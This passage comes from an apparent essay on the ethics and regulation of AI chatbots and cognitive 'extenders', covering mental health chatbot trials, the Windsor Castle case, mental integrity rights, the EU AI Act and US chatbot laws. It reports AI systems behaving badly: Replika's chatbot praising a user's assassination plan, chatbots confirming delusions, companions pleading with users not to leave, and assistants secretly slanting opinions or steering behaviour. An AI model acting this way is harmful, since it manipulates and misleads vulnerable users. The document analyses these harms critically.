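Guardians and doctors also need to know whether a device helps. Researchers have tested several chatbots that offer emotional support, though people use most of them too loosely to count as extenders. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the Therabot trial the first of a generative AI therapy chatbot. For that trial, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms; 106 used the chatbot and the rest were on a waiting list. Three trials published in 2026 used comparisons other than a waiting list.

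| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | Symptoms fell by 51% on average in users with depression |
| Kai | 995 distressed university students | In-person group therapy; waiting list | Anxiety fell by about two points more than in either other group |
| A chatbot based on solution-focused therapy | 185 adults | ChatGPT; assessment only | No significant differences in depression or anxiety |
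| A maternal health chatbot | 400 people who were pregnant or had a young baby | Monthly children's books | No effect on anxiety or depression after a year |

Some of the 51% fall among Therabot's users would probably have happened anyway, since people tend to join such trials when they feel especially bad.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, ran a 12-week trial of Kai, a conversational AI agent. ConsultantLive reports that among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of those using Kai no longer had clinical levels at the end, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. Kai's advantage in average anxiety was almost the same over group therapy (2.17 points) as over the waiting list (2.15). Group therapy therefore did about as much for average anxiety as waiting did, so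 the trial doesn't show that Kai is better than human therapy that works. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* adds that students rated their own symptoms, that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up, and that Kai didn't help with post-traumatic stress.

The other two trials are less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared their therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, but they acknowledge that they may have needed a larger sample and a longer trial to find an effect. The maternal trial was larger and followed people for a year. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that participants who used the chatbot more were also more anxious. The chatbot may have made them more anxious, or anxious people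 may have used it more.

Reviews that pool many trials find small or moderate benefits. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises one covering 20 randomised trials, 14 of which had a high risk of bias. Depression fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect that a stricter analysis couldn't distinguish from zero, and anxiety showed no clear change. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of studies with students, found that both depression and anxiety improved by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with little or no help. It found no reliable advantage in two comparisons with another conversational program.

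These averages may justify offering a chatbot to someone who would otherwise get nothing, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such user. Few of the 20 trials reported much about safety. According to EurekAlert!, Kai also had people on call at all hours and alerted them when it detected acute distress. The results therefore can't show that Kai would be safe without those people.

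### Delusions that a person and a chatbot build together

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his chatbot companion on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan wise. After his arrest, doctors judged that he had psychosis, a loss of contact with reality.

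In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) uses the case to argue that a delusion can be spread across a person and an AI system. Osler starts from the idea that thinking is distributed, to varying degrees, over people and the things they use, and describes two ways this can go wrong.

In the first case, the AI introduces the error. Osler imagines an Otto who keeps his memories in a chatbot. It lists an invented museum among his favourite places and perhaps shows him a generated picture of himself there. He may then seem to remember a visit that never happened. In the second case, the error begins with the user, and the chatbot confirms it and adds detail. Chail used Sarai partly as a tool for storing and developing his plans, but Sarai also answered him like another person. People check what is real by asking others, as when someone who hears a ringing noise asks whether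 anyone else can hear it. When a chatbot agrees with a user's private fantasy, the user can feel that another person shares it.

Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement may have helped Chail to act on his. One case can't establish this, because nobody knows what he would have done without the app. Osler's account also covers people with no psychiatric history, such as Eugene Torres, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false reality after discussing with ChatGPT whether the world is a simulation.

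The danger exists whether or not Chail's delusion was literally partly in the software. Osler also explains why better fact-checking won't remove it. A chatbot asked how to recover an inheritance that the user's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault can't tell whether the inheritance exists, so it tends to build on the user's story. Helen's glasses have an advantage here because they have a camera. Vold and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a device that describes what is actually in front of a patient could help the patient dismiss hallucinations.

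### Noticing danger and acting on it

Newer models can do much better than Sarai. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots with users who expressed delusions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 already scored near the top of the safety scale, while four open models had clear failures. Telling those four to look for delusional beliefs before replying wasn't always enough. They confirmed fewer delusions only when they were also told how to respond.

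*SAFE-Teen* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing and acting in conversations with simulated teenagers. The researchers examined the reasoning that nine chatbots produced before answering. An automated judge failed 66% of replies when the chatbot had missed a risk in its reasoning, and still failed 58% when the chatbot had noticed the risk but hadn't planned everything the situation called for. In some of the latter cases, the chatbot dropped the subject of counselling because the teenager had already declined it.

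That restraint would be polite with an adult who didn't want a gym membership. A teenager thinking about self-harm may refuse out of fear or shame, so a soft paternalist would ask again. But some teenagers stop talking to anyone who keeps mentioning counsellors, and the judge applied the researchers' own standard. The failure rates therefore measure how often chatbots departed from that standard, not how often a real teenager would have come to harm.

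OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that comes to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also said that an updated model met the company's own standard in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%.

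These numbers count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures for Claude, which count conversations. Independent research doesn't show how often chatbots cause harm either. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of mental harm from chatbots but couldn't establish how often flattery or false information caused any of them.

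### When the company steps in

Chatbots now remind people to take breaks, and companies pass sensitive messages to a different model or discourage emotional reliance. Bye and Kuhlmann argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) that such limits are themselves interventions in thinking. Some people, including some autistic users, report that long conversations with an AI suit the way they think. For them, an interruption can break their train of thought, whether or not the chatbot is part of their mind.

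Bye and Kuhlmann object that companies and regulators presume anyone with a close relationship to a chatbot is confused, and can treat the user's disagreement as a further symptom. They contrast this with doctors prescribing addictive painkillers, who screen each patient instead of assuming that all will become dependent. They also point out that restrictions can make it harder to see what users lose. People who expect ridicule stop describing what they gained from a chatbot, and designers then conclude that users had little to lose.

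They want companies to justify these limits and to keep a public register of changes, with the evidence for each. Users would have more control over what a chatbot remembers and when a conversation ends. Users could also challenge a restriction, and the company would have to explain its reasons instead of repeating its policy.

The duty-of-care reply is that a company that invites people to confide in its product, and can detect signs of danger in what they write, can't ignore a threat to someone's life. It also can't rely entirely on users' own reports, because someone who is delusional may sincerely say they have never thought so clearly. Bye and Kuhlmann accept much of this. They call a duty of care non-negotiable and don't oppose crisis intervention or safeguards against clearly evidenced harms.

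Separating standing limits from emergencies narrows the disagreement. A company that plans to end every conversation after an hour has time to publish its reasons and hear objections first. When a user describes a plan to die tonight, the company has to justify intervening by rules it published beforehand, and any objections have to wait until afterwards.

False alarms matter even in emergencies. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users at risk of suicide and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. If 0.15% of users are at risk, then among a million users it will correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985. Only about one flagged user in eight is at risk, and the others might include a novelist, a nurse and someone grieving for a brother.

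This is a strong reason to begin with the least intrusive response that could work. Asking directly whether someone is thinking about suicide takes the novelist a few seconds to answer and may help the person at risk. Locking the account would annoy the novelist and could leave the person at risk alone at the worst moment. A chatbot has many options besides giving up or repeating a helpline number. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) classifies chatbots' replies partly by whether they urge the user to stay in contact, to go where other people are, or to put distance between themselves and anything they could use to harm themselves. Calling an emergency service against someone's will is much harder to justify and requires evidence that the danger is serious and immediate.

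Evidence that a person is in danger should come from what they say or do. Being lonely or autistic isn't such evidence, and neither is talking to a chatbot for three hours. As with Helen's walk in the rain, a user's objection to being interrupted can't count as proof that the interruption was needed.

If the company switches a user to a more cautious model, it should also show them a notice explaining why. A person with paranoid beliefs might treat the notice as proof of a plot, so the company should word it carefully. But they would have better grounds for suspicion if they later discovered a secret switch.

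An intervention also needs an end point. Mill's passer-by has to let go once the man understands that the bridge is unsafe. A company should likewise restore normal service when the danger has passed, or have a trained person review the case if it can't tell whether it has. The record needs a limit too. If Lewis tells his device one evening that he wishes he were dead, an adult he trusts should know that night, but his teachers shouldn't still be reading about it when he is fifteen.

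## Putting the tests together on particular cases

If Lewis tells his device that he wishes he were dead, telling someone else would break his confidence but might save his life. This counts against the intervention on a test of consent but in its favour on a test of harm. So it matters whether failing one test is enough to make an intervention wrong, or whether it must fail several.

### Requiring every condition at once

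Ienca and Andorno (2017) consider an action a threat to mental integrity only if it directly manipulates neural signals, lacks informed consent, and causes harm. One of their examples is a criminal who takes over an electric wheelchair by overriding the brain signals its user steers it with.

Cassinadri also requires three conditions, but changes two of them. The influence has to significantly bypass the person's reasoning, whether it arrives through an electrode or the eyes. The harm has to be mental, either suffering or lost function. Lost function can affect the biological person or the person as extended by a device. Rita Leggett's distress after surgeons removed her implant was suffering, and the return of her seizures was a loss of function in the biological person. She also lost the abilities to plan and regulate herself that the implant had given her, which was a loss of function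 in the extended person. Cassinadri treats suffering as generally confined to the biological person, because suffering in the device would be possible only if consciousness could extend into it.

The change to the first condition matters most for extenders. If Helen's glasses learned to frighten her so that she wore them longer, they would do it through her eyes and ears. Ienca and Andorno's conditions would not cover this, but Cassinadri's would.

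If a definition requires all three conditions, only one of their eight possible combinations counts as wrong, but if it requires any one of them, seven do. That is far too many, because the seven include an anaesthetic the patient asked for, an upsetting film and a stranger's unrequested compliment. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel similarly object that if the right to mental integrity is defined broadly, violations are everywhere and the serious ones start to look trivial. Tesink and colleagues define the right as protection from mental interference without consent. Cassinadri objects that this version can be used to show that somebody wronged Leggett, but not how many different harms she suffered.

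Some interventions are wrong even though they don't meet all three conditions. Cassinadri borrows two cases from Douglas, in which one manipulator secretly makes Lucien's dreams gloomy and another secretly makes them less gloomy. Only the first causes harm, so only the first violates Lucien's mental integrity. On Cassinadri's account, the second still violates a separate right, cognitive liberty, which protects people's control over their own minds.

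Ienca and Andorno fill the same gap with a right to psychological continuity, which protects a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes they haven't agreed to, even harmless ones. They apply it to subliminal advertising that makes people prefer one product to another. If people had only a right to mental integrity, a company could secretly alter its customers' tastes without violating that right.

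Keeping the rights separate also makes it easier to say what an intruder did. Cassinadri compares three attacks on a patient's brain stimulator:

| Attack | Cognitive liberty | Mental privacy | Mental integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker who knows nothing about the patient damages brain tissue by overstimulating it | Violated | Respected | Violated |
| A spy briefly locks the patient out of the device that controls the settings | Violated | Violated | Respected, unless the lockout lasts |
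| A hacker uses stolen records of the patient's chronic pain to cause more pain | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Even together, these rights don't cover every wrong. Cassinadri can count the fraudster's false label in Helen's glasses as tampering with her extended mind, but not the same lie told at the door. She could lose just as much money either way, so a definition of mental integrity can't replace the ordinary rules against lying, threatening and exploiting people.

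### Outcomes, duties and character

Definitions don't settle what to do when two people's claims conflict. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. The company then redesigns the app to run on many kinds of device. The new version could help millions, but the company can no longer afford to maintain the original.

Clowes and colleagues compare three approaches to such conflicts. Consequentialists judge an action by its effects on everyone affected, so they might accept the loss to the early users for the sake of the millions. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some actions are wrong even when they do more good than harm. A strict version would forbid the company to make the change, because the change would damage the thinking of people who depend on the app. Virtue ethics is concerned with the habits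 and character traits that help people to flourish. A virtue ethicist might advise people to rely only on technology they understand well enough to know when it could fail or mislead them. They suggest that the first two approaches may be more useful to policymakers and companies, and virtue ethics to individuals deciding how to live with their devices.

Real companies could face this choice. According to the Alzheimer's Society, three out of four people in trials of the CrossSense glasses reported a significant improvement in their quality of life. Some of them might badly miss the glasses if the maker stopped supporting the prototype.

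The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a consequentialist also has to consider cheaper ways of getting the same benefit. If 20 people had tested the app and supporting each cost £1,000 a year, the total would be £20,000 a year, which is very little for a product with millions of users. Duty-based ethics seems right that the company has a special obligation to these 20 people, because it invited them to depend on the app. But a ban on changing anything that people rely on would also block urgent security patches. The advice from virtue ethics comes too late for the testers, and people with Alzheimer's disease may not be able to follow it. The best answer probably combines the first two approaches, so that the company has a duty to keep supporting the testers but can choose the cheapest way to do it.

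### Five cases

The same tests can now be tried on five more specific cases:

- **The correction.** Helen's glasses have been giving her new neighbour the previous neighbour's name. The maker corrects this overnight without telling her.
- **The points.** Lewis's device gives him points for concentrating.
- **The writing assistant.** It favours one party's policies in the text it suggests, and its users don't know.
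- **The companion.** It pleads with its user to stay whenever she says goodbye.
- **The coach.** A smoker has asked it to help him quit. It learns when he is likely to give in and suggests walking routes that avoid places where people smoke.

| Test | Correction | Points | Writing assistant | Companion | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work through reasoning? | No, it changes a stored name | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
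| Is it hidden? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only in detail |
| Is there valid consent? | Implied | From his parents | Only to help with writing | Only to conversation | Yes |
| What happens to the user's values? | Nothing | He may start working only for points | Political opinions may shift | She may put the app before other people | They change as he wished |
| What is left without the device? | Her memory is no worse | Unknown until tested | Perhaps the shifted opinions | Perhaps distress | Ideally, the new habit |
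| Does it meet Cassinadri's three conditions? | No, it does no harm | Only if it harms him | Probably not | Rarely | No, he consented |
| Verdict | Acceptable, with a note afterwards | Acceptable on trial | Unacceptable | Unacceptable as a routine | Acceptable while he can stop it |
| Deciding test | Consent | Values | Hidden influence | Reasoning | Consent |

The table leaves out whether each device is part of the user's mind, because that wouldn't change any of the verdicts. It also leaves out Ienca and Andorno's conditions, because none of the five devices directly manipulates neural signals. Two of the five are unacceptable even though neither clearly meets Cassinadri's three conditions, so failing to meet them isn't evidence that an extender is harmless. Meeting all three is still good evidence of a serious wrong.

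The correction is acceptable because Helen wears the glasses to learn people's true names. She or her daughter should still get a note about the change, because a familiar face with an unfamiliar name could alarm her. If the maker had used the same overnight update to add that the neighbour recommends a particular pharmacy, her wish for accurate names would not have justified that addition.

Lewis's points are the most uncertain case. His parents can consent to his trying the device, but they also have to watch what it does to him. Ienca and Andorno discuss a child whose brain stimulator reduces the symptoms of a disorder but changes the child's personality in a way the child finds disturbing. If the parents refused to have it removed because the symptoms had improved, they could be acting against the child's right to psychological continuity. Points are much milder than electrodes, but the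 same reasoning applies. If Lewis stopped reading for pleasure because it earned no points, better marks at school would not be enough to justify continuing. His parents could test this by switching the points off for a fortnight and seeing what he still chose to do.

The writing assistant is unacceptable because most people who ask for help with their prose wouldn't want somebody else adjusting their politics. A party volunteer who deliberately chose an assistant that wrote in the party's voice would have no such complaint. For everyone else, a warning label probably wouldn't be enough, since warnings didn't reduce the shift in people's opinions in the autocomplete experiments. The maker can't excuse a deliberate slant by saying that no assistant is perfectly neutral. The difficulty of being neutral is a reason to measure the slant and reduce it.

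Although the companion's pleas aren't hidden, one objection to them is that they don't depend on why the user is leaving. The app makes the same plea to a user who is bored and to one whose baby is crying. One delayed goodbye doesn't matter much, but a companion that does this every night for a year could take a lot of time from the rest of her life. If she had just described a plan to kill herself, however, the chatbot would have an excellent reason to ask her to keep talking.

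The coach also uses information about when its user is weak, but he asked it to, for a purpose of his own. Vold and Hernández-Orallo point out that it could remind him that certain situations will be difficult, which leaves more of the decision to him than quietly changing his route. If it also steers him away from friends who smoke for months, he may lose those friends as well as give up cigarettes. He consented only to giving up cigarettes, so the coach should show him whom he has been seeing less often. The best result would be for him to stay off cigarettes without the coach, which would then no longer be an extender by the usual definition.

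### Harm with consent

Deep brain stimulation, one of Ienca and Andorno's own examples, is a problem for making lack of consent a necessary condition. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into a patient's brain. Patients give informed consent, so by the second condition the treatment can't threaten their mental integrity. Yet Ienca and Andorno also want the right to mental integrity to protect these patients from side effects, such as apathy or hallucinations, that are out of proportion to the benefit.

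Cassinadri's view that patients can knowingly accept a side effect in exchange for relief makes the definition consistent, but it also makes it hard to argue that some harms are disproportionate even when the patient knew about them.

Suppose a professional translator accepts an extender that will double her output but, as the maker truthfully warns her, will also take away most of her unaided skill. She has agreed to this loss of function. A good question for her, from virtue ethics, is whether she would still be the kind of translator she wants to be. If she decides that the money is worth it, nobody else seems entitled to stop her.

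Her consent doesn't excuse everything the maker does, though. If a version that gave hints would raise her output nearly as much and preserve most of her skill, the maker should offer it, because consent is a poor defence for a harm the maker could easily have avoided. Her consent also covers only her own loss. A doctor who agreed to an extender that weakened her ability to find growths unaided would put patients at risk without their consent.

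### Benefit without consent

Now suppose the maker of Reko's assistant secretly adjusts his evening music and the timing of his messages so that he goes to bed earlier. He sleeps better and never finds out why. The adjustment doesn't harm him, so it doesn't violate his mental integrity on either definition, but it could still violate his cognitive liberty or psychological continuity.

English law on the body suggests why the maker might still have wronged Reko. Douglas and Forsberg quote a judge who said bodily integrity includes both having one's body "whole and intact" and making decisions about it. An operation without the patient's consent takes that decision away from them, even if it goes well. The maker has done something similar to Reko, though on a much smaller scale.

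Even if better sleep is worth more than being asked, as a strict consequentialist could reply, the maker could have achieved both by asking him. It would also have learned whether he stays up late for a reason, perhaps to talk to a sister in another time zone. Benefit is a much better justification when there is no chance to ask, as when Helen reaches for a hot hob. If explaining the method in advance would spoil it, the maker could ask for general permission, for example to try several ways of helping him sleep and tell him afterwards which one worked.

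If Reko discovers the change and is pleased, he can choose to keep it, but his gratitude doesn't give the maker permission to try something else in secret. Other users may have had the same adjustment and slept no better, and they are unlikely to tell the maker because they never noticed it.

A change made without consent is harder to reject when it benefits other people. Ienca and Andorno don't treat these rights as absolute, and they leave open whether society could ever justify compulsory treatment for persistent violent offenders. Cassinadri considers a brain stimulator that restrains a convicted sex offender. It might be a justified violation of his cognitive liberty, but could stop being justified if it also caused him great pain. Both discussions concern people who have committed serious crimes, and a court could hear evidence and allow an appeal before imposing the intervention. A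 company would have no comparable authority to secretly make its users calmer, even if their families found them easier to live with.

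## Where laws and company rules draw the line

If a company secretly made its users calmer and nobody came to harm, it would probably not break the EU's ban on manipulative AI. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it applies only when four conditions hold at once:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
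2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to. They have to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, and lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

### How the EU's conditions fit an extender

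The European Commission interpreted these conditions in February 2025 in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines don't bind courts, but regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

The second condition covers techniques such as directing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another, even if nobody intended the manipulation. If Lewis's device learned by itself that anxiety makes him work, its maker couldn't escape the ban by showing that no engineer chose the method. The maker would have a better defence if the effect was incidental and it had taken proper precautions. The ban can also cover an influence that people notice but can't resist, so a companion's pleas are not exempt just because the user sees through them.

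For the third condition, regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, an idea borrowed from consumer law. This test suits an advertisement shown to millions of people better than an extender, which may have learned a weakness that only one person has. The European Commission therefore allows regulators to consider a specific individual when manipulation is highly personalised. The Commission also counts effects on opinions and beliefs as part of the impairment, but Article 5(1)(a) still requires a decision, so it may not cover a writing assistant that has only moved someone's views on school tests by half a point.

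The fourth condition excludes the most. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and regulators should consider how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how it accumulates and how vulnerable the victims are. The number of people affected also matters, but under the guidelines the effect on each individual must be significant. If a companion app's pleas took ten minutes a day from each of a million users, they would together lose about 167,000 hours daily, yet a regulator could find that no single user had suffered significant harm.

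Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a robot that seriously worsens older people's mental health by forcing them into activities. This ban would protect both Lewis and Helen, but not a lonely adult, because the Commission reasons that anybody can be lonely. Article 5(1)(a) might still apply to a lonely adult.

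The two bans would probably treat four of the cases discussed earlier as follows:

| Case | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Does a ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses that frighten Helen so that she wears them longer | She keeps them on | Likely if the fear persists | Probably, under 5(1)(b) |
| A companion that pleads with its user to stay | She stays | Only if she becomes seriously dependent | Sometimes |
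| A writing assistant with a hidden political slant | Unclear | Hard to show for any one user | Probably not |
| An assistant that secretly gets Reko to bed earlier | He goes to bed | None | No |

### Consent and persuasion in the guidelines

Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention consent, but the European Commission considers it when distinguishing manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it. By this standard, language-learning software that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it discloses them and people freely choose to use it. A company that secretly reads customers' emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them. Reko's assistant does much the same when it waits until he is tired to offer a subscription.

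Doctors and therapists may use subliminal techniques if they follow the law and medical standards and get explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. This would let Helen's daughter consent for her, so Helen's protection would depend heavily on how well those standards limit what a representative can approve.

In another example, a therapy chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Its example doesn't specify whether users agreed to the technique. So the ban doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that a smoker asked for help and one that influences him secretly, as long as neither is likely to harm him. Data protection or consumer law might still forbid the secret one.

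The Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on other users, so it probably wouldn't apply to a daughter who set Helen's glasses to hide the front door. The maker of the glasses would still have to comply with the ban, and could refuse to offer such a setting.

### Enforcement and two new proposals

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state has to name an authority as its contact point, but in March the Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27 states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI labs, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*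 (Euronews, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Makers of extenders can learn little from these inquiries about how regulators will interpret "significant harm".

Legislators amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change its conditions for prohibiting manipulation. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two added prohibitions that took effect on 2 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content without the consent of the person shown.

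The European Commission has also considered whether to extend the list of bans. According to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most participating member states saw no need to change the list yet. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed more prohibitions. The Commission decided to monitor AI companions, self-help chatbots and addictive design. It also consulted a database of 3,791 AI incidents, drawn mostly from media reports, but this is a poor way to find hidden steering because people don't report influence they don't notice.

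Two proposals would go further than the current bans, though neither is law. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would forbid online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulator wouldn't have to show significant harm. The rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, so the slanted writing assistant might break it even if the AI Act doesn't ban the assistant. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

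The proposal is weaker on Reko's late-night offers. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising covers only minors and the use of sensitive data such as health records. The general rule on interfaces might fill this gap. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

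The other proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, deals with minors. It would require makers of AI companions and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and would stop these systems from reusing what they learned in a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

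The first rule accounts for harm that can come from a long series of innocent messages. But makers would have to predict when a child's attachment will become dependence, and a design that is safe for a 17-year-old might not be safe for a ten-year-old. The memory rule is blunter, because an extender that can't remember its user is less able to exploit him but also less able to help him. If the rule applied to Lewis's device, the device could remember that he had talked about wanting to die, but might have to forget that he concentrates best in the mornings.

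### Brain data and freedom of thought

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or alter the nervous system. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children and calls for tighter rules on products that influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It also covers other bodily data, such as eye movements, when somebody uses them to infer mental states. This makes it relevant to Lewis's device, which tracks his gaze but doesn't touch his brain. The recommendation isn't binding, so makers don't have to follow it unless governments turn it into law.

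Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to say that technology must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information it produces. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought a headset from the company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence. He sued, and in August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. The court also told the authorities to assess the headset before Emotiv could keep selling it.

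Emotiv argued that Girardi had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data before using it for research. The court held that such research needs its own specific consent, which is close to the rule that an extender's maker should ask again before using stored data for a new purpose. The court also acted without waiting for anyone to misuse the recordings. But the case was about taking information from a brain, not influencing one. It is also uncertain whether a Chilean court would give the same special protection to a diary in Helen's glasses.

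Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, a right that seems to cover influence on people's thinking. States may never restrict this right, though they may sometimes restrict what people say or do. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, said that it includes the freedom to keep one's thoughts private, not to be punished for them, and not to have them impermissibly altered.

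The difficulty is deciding which influences are "impermissible". The right allows no exceptions, so a court that read it broadly would have to condemn every influence it covered, however slight or useful. For example, a right against all influences that bypass reasoning would prohibit perfume. Courts can read the right narrowly instead, but then it may protect people only from extremes such as forced indoctrination. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre thinks the existing right can deal with modern technology if people use it, whereas Ienca and Andorno prefer new rights with clearer boundaries. New rights that allow exceptions seem more useful in cases about extenders, because a judge could then weigh how large an influence was and what it was for.

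### Chatbot laws in the United States

American states have mostly regulated what chatbots must disclose and how they respond to danger. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. The company also needs a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

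These duties apply even when nobody is harmed, but only people who suffered an injury can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does little to restrict how a chatbot keeps people talking. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the method behind loot boxes, but legislators removed that provision. A companion could therefore remind a teenager that it isn't human and, in the next message, plead with her to stay. In the experiment with Jessie, people stayed longer although they knew they were talking to a program, so the reminder alone may not help much.

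New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires similar reminders for adults too. Washington's House Bill 2225 of 2026 more directly targets manipulative methods of keeping minors engaged, such as simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave.

Illinois regulates the job an AI does rather than the method it uses. Since August 2025 it has forbidden companies to offer AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. The law would therefore stop a company from selling a therapy chatbot even if good trials showed that it worked. An unhappy person could still use an AI companion that never claims to offer therapy, and that companion would not have a therapist's duties. Glasses that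 only name Helen's visitors would probably fall outside all four laws.

### What companies tell their models

Company rules can cover influences that no statute mentions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on five values, which ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support human agency and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that left Reko content but unable to plan his own week would not meet that standard.

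OpenAI has made some of this guidance a default, which in the Spec usually means that a developer or user can change it. That is sensible when Reko wants a letter written and doesn't want to learn how to write it. But a company that builds an extender on OpenAI's model might have a commercial reason to turn that default off, and Reko might never find out.

The new Spec also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend. This could help an extender notice that a request is out of character, but it could also repeat the dieter's problem, in which old habits count for more than a new decision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice, so the reorganisation may not change much. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and help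 little with difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals with manipulation more directly. It says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset to find out, it should treat this as a warning sign. This resembles the disclosure test for hidden steering, except that the model applies it to itself, so the test might miss flattery that the model has learned without representing it as flattery.

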